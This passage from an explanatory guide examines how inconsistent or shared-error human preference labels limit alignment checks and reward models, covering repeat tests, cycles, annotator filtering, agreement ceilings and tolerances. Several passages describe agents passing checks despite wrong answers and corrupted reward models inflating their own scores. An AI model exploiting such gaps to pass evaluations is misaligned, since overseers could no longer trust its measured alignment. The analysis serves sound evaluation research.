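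*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of AI assistants that remember personal details about their users, included a small test of whether participants gave the same answers twice. Participants compared two replies to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one of the replies could draw on the remembered details. They answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier answers.

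| First answer | Preferred the same reply three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Someone answering at random would have preferred the same reply again about 41% of the time, because about 18% of the study's answers were ties and a tie on the second occasion counted as a change. Even the slight preferences therefore probably contained some information. The gap of 15 percentage points between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 22 points.

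The researchers nevertheless built and tested their model using only the "much better" pairs, which were 291 of the 673 pairs that had a preference. This is reasonable for a model that needs clear examples, but in an alignment check it would remove the close calls, so an agent could get all of them wrong and still pass. The remaining answers aren't fully reliable either, since people failed to repeat 12 of the 46 strong preferences.

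*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found much more consistent answers. Eight annotators rated how similar two AI replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each rated three pairs a second time, with the replies' positions swapped and at least 12 other items in between. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no score changed by more than one point.

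Differences between the two studies could explain the contrast. Judging similarity doesn't require a preference, and people may remember an answer they gave 12 items earlier. Staying within one point is also a lenient standard, which different annotators met in 78–84% of their comparisons with each other. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a one-point move from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a change. A tester who wants judgments that will still hold next week should wait days before repeating a question, and should report the standard for consistency along with the result.

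### People who change their answers on purpose

Some people deliberately change their answer when a question is repeated, though the change can look like a mistake or a guess. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students to choose between pairs of bets, where each bet paid one of four equally likely amounts. In the first part, they repeated questions far apart and without warning. In a later part, students saw the same question three times in a row and knew in advance that they would. The experimenters paid students for one choice drawn at random from the two parts.

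When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once. When the repeats were announced and consecutive, 71% still did. In the consecutive repeats, students usually spent about seven seconds on their first answer to a difficult question and two seconds on each repeat. Two seconds is barely enough time to move the mouse, so they were probably not thinking the question through again. Of those who varied their answers to consecutive repeats, 79% said afterwards that they had done so on purpose, and 12% said they had changed their minds. Many said they wanted to spread their risks. At least once, 29% of the students paid a small fee to let a simulated coin choose for them.

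Nearly all the variation occurred in four "hard" pairs, where neither bet was clearly better. The difference in average payout explained little of this. In one of the easier pairs, the better bet paid only half a token more on average (a token was worth 5 cents), but it never paid less than the other bet, and hardly anyone wavered. In two of the hard pairs, the difference was over seven tokens, yet at least 39% of students wavered on each. This is hard to reconcile with the formula with β, in which people waver most when two options are worth nearly the same to them. Allowing for each student's attitude to risk did not resolve this. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the main pattern and found that people varied their answers most when prominent features of the bets, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes, conflicted.

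The behaviour also occurs with larger stakes and in choices other than bets. With ten times the stakes and only one question, half of 26 students varied their answers. So did 34% of 47 students choosing between earlier and later payments, and 42% of 57 choosing how to divide money among three people. This last choice, the closest of the three to a judgment about values, was between $13 each and a split of $17 for the person choosing, $27 for a second person and $1 for a third.

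Economists still disagree about how much of this inconsistency is deliberate. Agranov and Ortoleva classify 61% of the students as deliberate randomisers, but this assumes that tastes don't change between consecutive questions. Asking a question three times in a row may also suggest to participants that varied answers are welcome. An annotator judging how an assistant treated a stranger has no winnings to protect, so may be less likely to hedge.

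The results still give a tester reason not to treat every changed answer as carelessness. Someone torn between an honest reply and a kind one may pick each once because both matter to them. The tester can ask people why they changed their answer, or offer "I would accept either" as a separate option. Telling people that some questions repeat does not reliably make their answers consistent.

### Looking for cycles

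People often make circular choices (A over B, B over C and C over A) because a different feature stands out in each comparison. Suppose three assistants rebook a cancelled flight. A asks permission first, B finds the earliest arrival and C finds the lowest fare. Someone may choose A over B because A asked, B over C because B gets the traveller home sooner, and C over A because C's flight costs less. Repeating each comparison could miss this, because the same feature may stand out each time.

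Cycles are less useful for detecting guesswork. Three comparisons have eight possible patterns of answers, two of which are cycles, so someone who guesses produces a cycle in only a quarter of the triples. People with a perfectly clear ranking also produce some by accident. If a person values A one point above B and B one point above C, the formula with β = 1 gives these probabilities for the two possible cycles:

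- A over B, B over C, C over A: 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119 = 6.4%
- B over A, C over B, A over C: 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881 = 6.4%

Cycles in the two directions together make up nearly 13% of triples. Both directions are equally likely whatever the options are worth, so random error of this kind should produce as many cycles one way as the other. If most cycles run the same way, people are probably switching criteria in the same places. However, the lottery experiments showed that a surplus in one direction can also arise when people's choices about one option vary more than their choices about the others.

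When raters compare three replies in pairs, each reply should appear on the left once. A rater who always picks the left reply will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, producing a cycle every time.

### Including a plainly worse option

An option is plainly worse than another if it is worse in some respect and better in none, such as the same flight at a higher price. People who choose it have probably misread the question or not read it. Qiu and colleagues used a similar check, asking annotators to rate the similarity of two identical replies. Any attentive annotator should give the top score. Annotators did so in 46 of 48 cases and gave 4 out of 5 in the other two.

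Consistent answers to easy questions are weak evidence of consistent answers to harder ones. In Agranov and Ortoleva's first set of repeats, only about 6% of students were ever inconsistent when one bet was at least as good as the other in every respect, compared with 90% for the hard pairs. A tester who screened out the students who failed the easy items would have kept nearly everyone and learned almost nothing about their other answers.

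The flaw in the worse option also has to be easy to see. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) used two bets that each gave a 20% chance of €30. The first also gave a 42% chance of €9 and the second only a 38% chance, so the first was better. But a single random number decided the outcome of both bets, and for a fifth of the numbers the first paid nothing while the second paid €30. In a 1992 experiment with smaller stakes, 42% of people had chosen the second bet. Some may not have done the arithmetic, and others may have wanted to avoid the regret of missing the €30, so choosing the worse bet here is poor evidence of inattention.

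### Asking in a second format

The last check is to ask for the same judgment in another form, such as by having people choose between two replies and score each one later. This can reveal that answers shift systematically between formats. For example, people asked about two bets chose one but put a higher price on the other, even though their answers within each format were fairly steady.

The repeat test gives a baseline for how often choices and scores should agree. Suppose people repeat their choices 80% of the time, and two rounds of scores produce the same winner 80% of the time. If both formats measured the same judgment equally well, choices and scores should also match about 80% of the time. If they match only 60% of the time, random error alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The gap doesn't show which format is at fault, and this comparison can't detect a bias that both formats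 share.

### The annotator who passes every check

The table shows how six imaginary annotators would do.

| Annotator | Swapped repeat | Cycles | Plainly worse option | Second format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | Contradiction half the time | Cycle in a quarter of triples | Wrong half the time | Many contradictions |
| Always picks the left reply | Contradiction every time | Cycle every time, if each option is on the left once | Wrong half the time | Many contradictions |
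| Guesses only on hard questions | Contradiction half the time on those questions | Some cycles | Passes | Contradictions on hard questions |
| Always favours the longer reply | Passes | Passes | Passes unless the worse reply is longer | Passes |
| Uses one criterion for choices and another for scores | Passes | Passes | Passes | Contradictions |
| Misreads the criterion in the same way each time | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

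The last annotator might judge an assistant's initiative by how convenient the new flight was. Their answers would then form a consistent ranking, but of convenience rather than initiative.

Disagreement between people who are each consistent is a warning sign. In the similarity study, annotators repeated their scores for meaning in 19 of 24 cases, but they agreed with one another less about meaning than about form (0.33 compared with 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They may have interpreted similarity in meaning differently, or interpreted it the same way but weighed the content of the replies differently.

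To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest supplementing the interviews with a statistical method called differential item functioning. It identifies questions that members of two groups answer differently despite having similar scores on the quality being measured. If two groups agree about an assistant's initiative except in cases with inconvenient flights, one group may be judging convenience instead.

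The tester can also build items that separate a suspected influence from the intended one. Qiu and colleagues took three pairs of replies that said rather different things and edited both replies in each pair to have the same kinds of headings, bullet points, openings, closings and emphasis. People rated these pairs as less alike in meaning than other pairs with similarly low computed similarity, but gave them equal or slightly higher overall scores. The similar appearance seems to have made up for the difference in content, though three pairs are too few to show how much.

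### Asking people to resolve their own contradictions

The most direct way to handle a contradiction is to show the person both answers and ask which they stand by. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this with 110 people, mostly students, in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first described six rules of consistent choice and asked each person whether they wanted each rule to make choices for them. About 85% said yes to each rule, compared with about 10% for deliberately absurd opposites, such as a rule that turns every set of preferences into a cycle.

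The participants then chose between lotteries picked to provoke rule violations. When their choices broke a rule they had adopted, they saw the choices and the rule side by side and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. Three of the rules correspond to the repeat, cycle and plainly-worse-option checks.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left both unchanged |
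|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same answer to the same question | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| No cycles | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Never choose a worse bet | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining cases, people changed something but did not reach a simple resolution. The first row seems to conflict with the evidence that people randomise deliberately, since nobody dropped the rule of answering the same way each time. People may like variety when they face the same bets repeatedly but still approve of consistency as a general principle.

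The figures may also overstate how many contradictions people regard as mistakes. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data to see whether people moved towards the sensible rules more than towards their absurd opposites. People clearly did so for only two of the six rules, the rule against cycles and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to also pick A from A and B. For the rule about repeated questions, too few people had adopted the opposite for a useful comparison.

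They then tested independence of irrelevant alternatives online with 451 people. Those who had adopted the rule and broken it changed their choices to fit it 21% of the time, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect was in the same direction as before, but most contradictions remained. More worryingly, 51% of the sample had adopted the opposite rule, which was absurd, so many people were probably agreeing to rules they had not understood. Testers who recruit annotators online should expect this too.

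Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original procedure made the rules look like the correct answer. They called each rule a "choice assistant", left out the absurd opposites, and showed all 237 participants every choice relevant to a rule, including those that didn't conflict with it. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if the person kept it and rejected the rule. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. That share may be lower for other kinds of question, because they had chosen bets where wanting to avoid regret gave people a reason to break the rules.

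How many contradictions people "correct" therefore depends heavily on how the tester presents them. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) broke each inconsistency down until it was obvious, then asked people to reconsider. For the three flight assistants, the tester might show all three choices together and ask, "Would you change any of these, or leave them as they are?" Showing some consistent sets of answers the same way would make it less obvious that the tester wants a change. The tester should also keep the original answers, because the review may have influenced the revised ones.

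Reviewing contradictions also tires people. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment that gave people more contradictions to review, they left 33% of the first ones unresolved and 65% of the last. So it is better to ask about a few contradictions that could change which AI systems pass. None of these studies involved AI, but the method should transfer best to judgments that people can explain by citing specific considerations, such as permission and cost.

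### Averaging the answers

Averaging a person's answers is appropriate when contradictions look like random error, and it avoids another round of questions. The tester should record how often the person chose each option, since a simple majority would not show that a preference is weak.

Averaging works badly for the other faults. In a cycle of three options, each option wins once and loses once, so the average is a three-way tie even if the person felt strongly about every comparison. When two formats disagree, the average may not represent anyone's judgment. In the lottery experiment, people valued a bet at £6.55 by their choices and £18.32 by direct statement, and neither method supports the midpoint of about £12.40. When people randomise deliberately, a result of 50% may mean they want some of each option, which an agent that always does the same thing would not give them.

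### Filtering out inconsistent people

A tester can also discard the answers of people who contradict themselves too often. This removes noise when someone chooses at random on every question, but it can have other effects, as the harm ratings in the PluriHarms dataset show.

Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms annotators at the median inconsistency. On a scale from 0 to 100, the more consistent half rated requests an average of 13.19 points more harmful. Across all annotators, inconsistency correlated with average harm rating at −0.65. This helps explain why removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

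They also describe the 13-point gap as the shift in average ratings caused by filtering, but removing the whole less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half the gap, or 6.6 points. That is still enough to change many verdicts. Suppose 32 of the 50 more consistent annotators call a request harmful, but only 16 of the other 50 do. An assistant that answers the request passes when everyone is included, because 48% call it harmful, but fails after filtering, when the share rises to 64%.

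The filter replaced the whole group's standard with that of its stricter members. Consistency alone doesn't justify this, because a person can be consistently too strict. The measure may also favour strict people. If someone scores nearly every request above 90, those scores can't differ by the 15 points that count as a contradiction. A person who distinguishes carefully between mild and serious requests may look inconsistent, particularly since many of the "similar" requests in this dataset were designed to differ in harm.

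Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so the evidence doesn't suggest that filtering would exclude the views of a particular social group. It also means a tester can't avoid inconsistency by recruiting different kinds of people. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether filtering leads to better AI models is an open question.

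The tester can check whether the people the filter removed were guessing or were more permissive. Random scores on a scale from 0 to 100 average about 50 for every request, so guessers would rate harmless requests too high and dangerous ones too low. More permissive people would give lower scores to most requests, including the mild ones. Removing guessers is easy to defend, but permissive people hold a different view of harm, and the tester needs a reason to exclude it.

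A safer filter excludes raters for failures that have little to do with values, such as choosing a plainly worse option or always picking the left reply. The tester should set the rule before seeing how any AI system scores, and publish the verdicts with and without the filter so readers can see if a system passes only one version.

### Recording a pair as undecided

The remaining option is to accept that the person has no settled answer. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), a later survey of the evidence, relates the wish to randomise to models of incomplete preferences, in which a person cannot rank some pairs of options. If someone has seen their contradictory answers and still can't choose, "undecided" describes them better than a forced choice.

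Being undecided is different from finding two options equally good. To tell which is the case, the tester can improve one option slightly, for example by adding a $5 voucher to one of the rebooked flights. Someone who thought the flights equally good should now take the one with the voucher, while someone torn between getting home early and being asked for permission will probably still be undecided.

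If two options are equally good, an agent loses nothing by choosing either. If the person is undecided because two important considerations conflict, the agent's choice may matter a great deal to them, and it may be best for the agent to ask. Leaving undecided pairs out of the score avoids failing an agent for a choice the person couldn't make either, but it also makes the check easier to pass. The tester should therefore report how many pairs were undecided and what they were about, because an agent that passes on 60 clear pairs has not shown that it can handle the 40 undecided ones that were left out.

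## Calculating how far inconsistency limits precision

Some random error remains in people's answers even after a tester has removed guessers and set aside undecided pairs. This error limits every agent's score, because a correct agent will not match a wrong label (one person's answer to one question). A tester can estimate the limit from how often labels agree, then use it to work out how many questions the check needs and how small a tolerance the answers can support.

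### The agreement ceiling

Suppose that each question has two options, that each label is right with probability a, and that errors are independent. Two labels agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agree) = a² + (1 − a)².

In the same way, an agent that is right with probability r matches a label with probability

P(match) = ra + (1 − r)(1 − a).

The tester can measure agreement and solve the first equation for a. If labels are right more often than not,

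a = (1 + √(2P(agree) − 1))/2.

A perfect agent has r = 1, so it scores a. This is the agreement ceiling.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic researchers and paid crowdworkers when choosing between AI replies. That gives a ≈ 0.755, so a perfect agent would score about 75.5%. An agent that is right 95% of the time would score only 2.5 points less.

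The 95% margin of error on a score of 75.5% is 1.96 × √(0.755 × 0.245/n), where n is the number of questions. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes about 1,100 questions. With that many, the tester would detect the weaker agent's shortfall only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,300 questions.

Other projects have had more consistent labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports agreement of about 73% in one group of annotators and 77% in another. The table shows how much this higher agreement improves precision.

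| Agreement between two labels | Perfect agent's score | Points lost by an agent that is right 95% of the time | Questions needed for a margin of error that small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75.5% | 2.5 | 1,100 |
| 73% | 83.9% | 3.4 | 450 |
| 77% | 86.7% | 3.7 | 330 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.5 | 100 |

The ceiling is also uncertain. Anthropic's 63% agreement rate comes from about 320 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 5 points. Agreement of 58% would put the ceiling at 70%, and agreement of 68% would put it at 80%. Only more questions with at least two labels would narrow this range, no matter how many questions the agent is tested on.

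*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same difficulty for AI judges, with human verdicts as the truth. The judge may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. A system that is right with probability r then scores 0.6r + 0.3 on average, which is too high if r is below 75% and too low if r is above it. The tester can recover r by subtracting 0.3 from the score and dividing by 0.6, but the division widens the margin of error. In one of their examples, people would have to judge about 200 of the answers to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 points, even with unlimited test questions.

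### Majority labels

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to argue that an AI system can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, although people often treat agreement between annotators as the limit. In the example above, annotators agree with each other 63% of the time, but a perfect agent agrees with them 75.5% of the time. *PromptOps* recommends comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. That comparison therefore shows whether the judge is as good as a single annotator. If people agree with each other 80% of the time, a perfect judge would match them 89% of the time.

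Combining labels raises the ceiling. The majority of three independent labels is right with probability

a³ + 3a²(1 − a),

which is about 0.85 when a is 0.755. Five labels raise this to 0.90 and nine to 0.95. With three labels per question, an agent that is right 95% of the time scores 3.5 points less than a perfect one, and about 400 questions give a margin of error that small. The tester has to write far fewer questions but still needs about 1,200 labels.

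A test of an AI judge in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) used 168 images labelled by four people. The judge agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with one another, but it agreed with their majority label better than any two people agreed with each other. The judge could do this without being more accurate than the people, because the majority label contains less random error than one person's labels.

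For scores on a scale, the limit applies to the correlation between an agent's scores and people's average scores. If ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the reliability of a single rating, roughly the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items, the highest correlation an agent can expect with the average of k ratings is

√(kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, asked people in two English urban areas how safe street scenes looked. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138, but with an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the ceiling on correlation was 0.737. Their system reached 0.262, so noisy ratings explain only part of its poor result. Thirty ratings per image would have raised the ceiling to about 0.91.

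### The smallest usable tolerance

The calculations so far give every label the same chance of being right. Under the formula with β, that chance depends on how much better one option is. If the options differ in value by Δ (the Greek letter delta), a person picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)). Keeping this error rate at or below δ (a small delta) requires

Δ ≥ ln((1 − δ)/δ)/β,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For an error rate of 5%, the gap must be at least 2.94/β.

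This is the smallest usable tolerance for single answers at that error rate. If the tester sets ε lower, some choices that should fail an agent will involve losses too small for people to recognise reliably. The labels will mark some of those choices as correct.

Suppose β is 0.2 per point on the island. A person picks a route that is 5 points better only 73% of the time, and the gap has to reach 14.7 points before they pick the better route 95% of the time, so a tolerance of 5 points is too fine for single answers. Majority votes can reduce this 95% limit to 1.85/β with three answers per question and 1.09/β with nine. Eleven answers per question would just support the 5-point tolerance. Beyond that, halving the limit takes about four times as many answers.

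Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used a reward model to score real AI replies to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, then simulated people choosing between the replies according to the formula. The simulated people erred 25% of the time, close to the 24.5% implied by 63% agreement, when β was about 1.3 on the reward model's scale. At that β, the smallest usable tolerance is about 2.2 points. If every pair of replies had the same gap in score, a 25% error rate would imply a gap of only 0.8 points, so the gap in a typical comparison is well below that tolerance.

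The formula seems to describe these choices fairly well. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to predict which reply crowdworkers would choose, and on helpfulness data its accuracy rose with the difference in scores almost exactly as the formula predicts. But this pattern holds across many crowdworkers and does not give β for any one person. A check may also need a larger tolerance than the minimum, depending on its purpose.

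### Shifts that more data cannot remove

Let b be the distance between the average answer and the right one, and σ (the Greek letter sigma) the standard deviation of individual answers. The expected squared error of an average of n independent answers is

b² + σ²/n.

More answers shrink only the second term. In PluriHarms, for example, the average harm scores of the two reactor requests were 15 points apart. If the requests really are equally harmful, at least one average is wrong by 7.5 points or more. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the random error in each average would be 2.5 points with a hundred people and 0.25 with ten thousand, but the two averages could still be 15 points apart.

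The same problem affects choices between two options. Suppose comparisons and ratings are both defensible ways to ask a question, and the tester has collected enough answers to make random error negligible, but the two formats still lead to different choices on a share s of the questions. Exactly one format is right on each of those questions, so at least one format is wrong on s/2 or more of all the questions.

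If s is 10%, an agent that always follows the comparisons scores 100% against them and 90% against the ratings. The scores are reversed for an agent that always follows the ratings. With 10,000 questions, the tester would know the 90% score to within 0.6 percentage points but still not know which agent is better aligned. In Bansal and colleagues' data, the winner depended on the format in 14% of pairs, though random error probably explains part of that.

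The tester should report both scores unless there is a separate reason to trust one format more. An agent that matches every comparison may be wrong on up to 10% of the questions, so the check cannot show that its error rate is below 10%.

Statistical methods can find some biases. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a method from 1979 that separates an annotator's consistent bias from random mistakes by estimating the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. The method can identify an annotator who is stricter than everyone else, but not a question wording that makes everyone too strict, because the annotators' answers are its only evidence of the truth.

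### When the ceiling is wrong

People make more mistakes on close pairs, and this can lower the ceiling a great deal. Suppose that every label is right on 26% of questions, and that people toss a coin on the other 74%. Two labels still agree 26 + 37 = 63% of the time, but a perfect agent scores 63% instead of 75.5%. Majority votes don't help, because on the coin-toss questions the majority is also right only half the time. If labels are right at least half the time on every question, the true ceiling is between 63% and 75.5%.

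How many points a weaker agent loses depends on which questions it gets wrong. An agent that is wrong on 5% of the questions loses 5 points if its mistakes are all on easy questions, and none if they are all on questions where human judgments split 50/50.

Tests of computer-generated speech come close to the extreme case. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026), 15 people compared each pair of clips from commercial systems, and individual listeners agreed with the majority 76% of the time. But the majorities of two random halves of the panel agreed only 53% of the time, compared with about 89% if each listener had been right 76% of the time on every pair. The 76% is misleadingly high because it covers only pairs with a clear majority, and because each listener's own vote counts towards that majority, which would produce about 60% agreement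 even if all 15 people voted at random.

When people are split on a question, their majority answer can also hide large differences between a good agent and a poor one. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, treated the majority verdict of five radiologists on chest X-rays as the truth, then tested three other radiologists and four AI models against it. The three radiologists matched the verdict 95% of the time when the five agreed, but 63% when the five split three to two. On spotting medical devices, the three radiologists' score, which accounts for both missed and false findings, fell from 0.98 on the clear cases to 0.72 on the split ones. The models scored about 0.76 on both, so they looked slightly better than the radiologists on the split cases and much worse on the clear ones.

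Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement, which would suit alignment checks too. However, clear cases may be a small part of the data. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each AI reply and were unanimous only about a quarter of the time.

The ceiling also misleads when people disagree because they want different things. Suppose two people agree with each other 63% of the time, but each repeats their own answers 90% of the time. With only random error, people with identical views would agree 90% of the time, so most of the disagreement comes from different views. Removing all random error would raise their agreement only to about 66%. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends asking the same annotators again for this reason, and notes that researchers rarely report the results.

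If an assistant is supposed to serve each person individually, the tester should score it against each person's own answers. A perfect assistant would then score about 95% in this example, above the 75.5% ceiling calculated from the disagreement between people. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they estimate how well a model could predict brain recordings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that one common method sets the ceiling too low when the recordings come from people whose brains respond differently, because it counts those differences as noise.

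When annotators make the same mistakes, their labels look more accurate than they are. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies containing links that didn't work. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), crowdworkers checked whether texts were consistent with their sources. Of the texts they unanimously called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original labels and the study's corrected labels.

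Suppose that every annotator is fooled on 10% of the questions and that labels are right 80% of the time on the rest. Two labels then agree about 71% of the time, which implies a ceiling of 83% on an agent's score. A perfect agent would score only 72%. An agent that is fooled on the same questions as the annotators, but is otherwise perfect, would score 82% and look almost flawless. More labels would make this worse, because a majority vote removes random mistakes and keeps shared ones.

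### An adjustment in practice

Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, adjusted for noisy labels when they tested a program that scores travel plans. Three travel experts judged each of 1,468 pairs of plans, and could prefer either plan or reject both. Any two experts agreed 71.7% of the time on average. With K possible answers, and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, the formula for agreement becomes

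P(agree) = a² + (1 − a)²/(K − 1).

With three possible answers, this gives an accuracy of 83.9% for a single expert. The program matched the experts' labels 60.3% of the time. Adjusting for the experts' errors raised its estimated accuracy to 68.9%, which Qu and colleagues describe as about 82% of the human ceiling.

This adjustment probably overstates the program's accuracy. The 60.3% is the program's agreement with the majority of three experts, but the calculation uses the accuracy of a single expert. If single experts are right 83.9% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 96% of the time, and the program's adjusted accuracy is only about 61%. The 60.3% also excludes pairs for which neither plan won a majority, so the program was choosing between two plans and could have scored 50% by guessing.

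Qu and colleagues also checked their model of the experts' errors. It predicted that all three experts would agree on 59.4% of the pairs, and they agreed on 59.0%. This match is weaker support for the model than it seems, because with only two possible answers, at least two of three labels always match. The rate of unanimity is therefore (3P(agree) − 1)/2, where P(agree) is the chance that two labels match, whatever causes the errors. A third answer makes the check informative only if people use it fairly often. A tester with two-option questions needs at least four labels on some of them to find out whether errors cluster.

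### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu's choice-blindness study also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu trained two small models on Anthropic's comparisons after swapping the preferred and rejected replies in a random 10% to 50% of the pairs. The reward signal, the average margin by which a model scored the preferred reply above the rejected one, halved at 16% swapped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

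Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which a model scored the preferred reply higher, changed much less.

| Training labels swapped | Fall in pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

One reason is that random swaps shrink the margin between two replies without necessarily changing which one scores higher. Another is that the test labels are noisy too. If they are right 75.5% of the time, every real loss of accuracy appears only about half as large. Wu takes the 63% agreement to mean that 10–15% of the labels were already wrong, but at that error rate, labels would agree about 75–82% of the time. If errors are independent, 63% agreement implies that 24.5% of the labels were wrong.

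In Wu's study, swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. But each swap reversed every label in its group, whereas people who find a pair difficult are more likely to guess, which leaves about half the labels right. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary mistakes on close pairs are especially harmful. When Gao and colleagues simulated people who made more random mistakes on close pairs, the AI models trained on their choices did about as well as those trained with the same number of mistakes spread evenly. The two studies used different training methods and measures, but together they suggest that consistent errors on close pairs do more damage than guessing.

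Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each prompt. With half the training labels swapped, the picks were no better than random ones when scored by a model trained on the original labels. But the corrupted model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from. Neither those scores nor the model's accuracy on old labels would reliably reveal the problem, so a tester who uses a reward model in place of human judges should have people compare some of its top picks with randomly chosen replies.

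## Building the test and setting its tolerance

Most people cannot write down a reward function, so a tester has to build the alignment check from their answers to simpler questions. Brown and colleagues propose a procedure for this and try it on a simulated driving task. The person sees two possible paths for a car in traffic and picks one, many times over. Some of these pairs then become the test, and an agent passes if it prefers the same path as the person in every pair. The procedure has four steps:

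1. Collect comparisons. An algorithm chooses each pair in light of the earlier answers, and turns all the answers into a probability distribution over the weights in the person's reward function.
2. Remove duplicate questions.
3. Remove close calls. The tester averages the distribution to get one estimated reward function, uses it to calculate how much better the chosen path is, and drops the pair if this gap is below the tolerance ε.
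4. Remove redundant questions, meaning those whose answers already follow from the others.

The algorithm in the first step comes from Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*. They showed that an earlier method could produce questions nobody can answer, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would halve the range of possible speeds, but people can't see the difference. Their own method picks the pair with the highest value of

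(uncertainty about the answer now) − (uncertainty about the answer if the reward function were known).

The first term is large when the remaining candidate reward functions predict different answers. The second is large when the person would choose almost at random. The algorithm therefore favours questions on which the candidates' predictions differ but that the person can answer with confidence. Bıyık and colleagues also allow the answer "About Equal", which Brown and colleagues left out.

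### A drawing with two weights

The island gridworld shows what each answer does. If both routes in a pair reach the goal, the reward for the goal cancels out and only two weights matter, one for ordinary cells and one for water. Each reward function is then a point on a graph, with the weight on ordinary cells on the horizontal axis and the weight on water on the vertical axis. The person's own reward function, with −1 for an ordinary cell and −50 for water, is slightly left of the origin and far below it.

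Suppose the person prefers a dry route of 30 ordinary cells to a wet route of 10 ordinary cells and one water cell. If o is the weight on ordinary cells and w the weight on water, this means that

30o > 10o + w, so w < 20o.

The boundary, w = 20o, is a straight line. It passes through the centre of the page because doubling both weights never changes a preference. Only reward functions on one side of the line are consistent with the person's answer, so the answer rules out half the page.

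Next, the person prefers the same wet route to a dry one of 90 cells, which means that w > 80o. The line w = 80o also cuts the page in half. The points consistent with both preferences form a narrow wedge at the lower left, where one water cell is as bad as between 20 and 80 ordinary cells. Any agent whose reward function lies in the wedge passes a test made of these two questions.

A third question might be whether the person prefers a dry route of 10 cells to a dry route of 30. They choose the shorter one, which implies that o is negative. That is already true everywhere in the wedge, so the fourth step removes this question. A program can find such questions by leaving out each one in turn and checking whether the wedge stays the same. Real reward functions have more weights, so the lines become flat surfaces in a space with more dimensions, but the method is the same.

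The wedge also shows how the tolerance works. When ε is 10 points, the best questions compare the wet route with dry routes that have 40 and 60 more ordinary cells, because the person's better option is then ahead by exactly 10 points. An agent that answers both correctly never loses more than 10 points at a single water cell. If the dry route is only 45 cells longer, the gap is 5 points. An agent that treats a water cell as being as bad as 42 ordinary cells would get this question wrong, although it never loses more than 8 points at a crossing. The third step removes the question because it would fail an agent that is within the tolerance.

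The questions left after removing close calls may still be too lenient. The original two questions, about routes 20 and 80 cells longer, both have gaps of 30 points, so the filter keeps them. An agent that treats a water cell as equal to 21 ordinary ones answers both correctly, but it would cross water to save 22 cells, which leaves the person 28 points worse off.

### The simulation and the pilot

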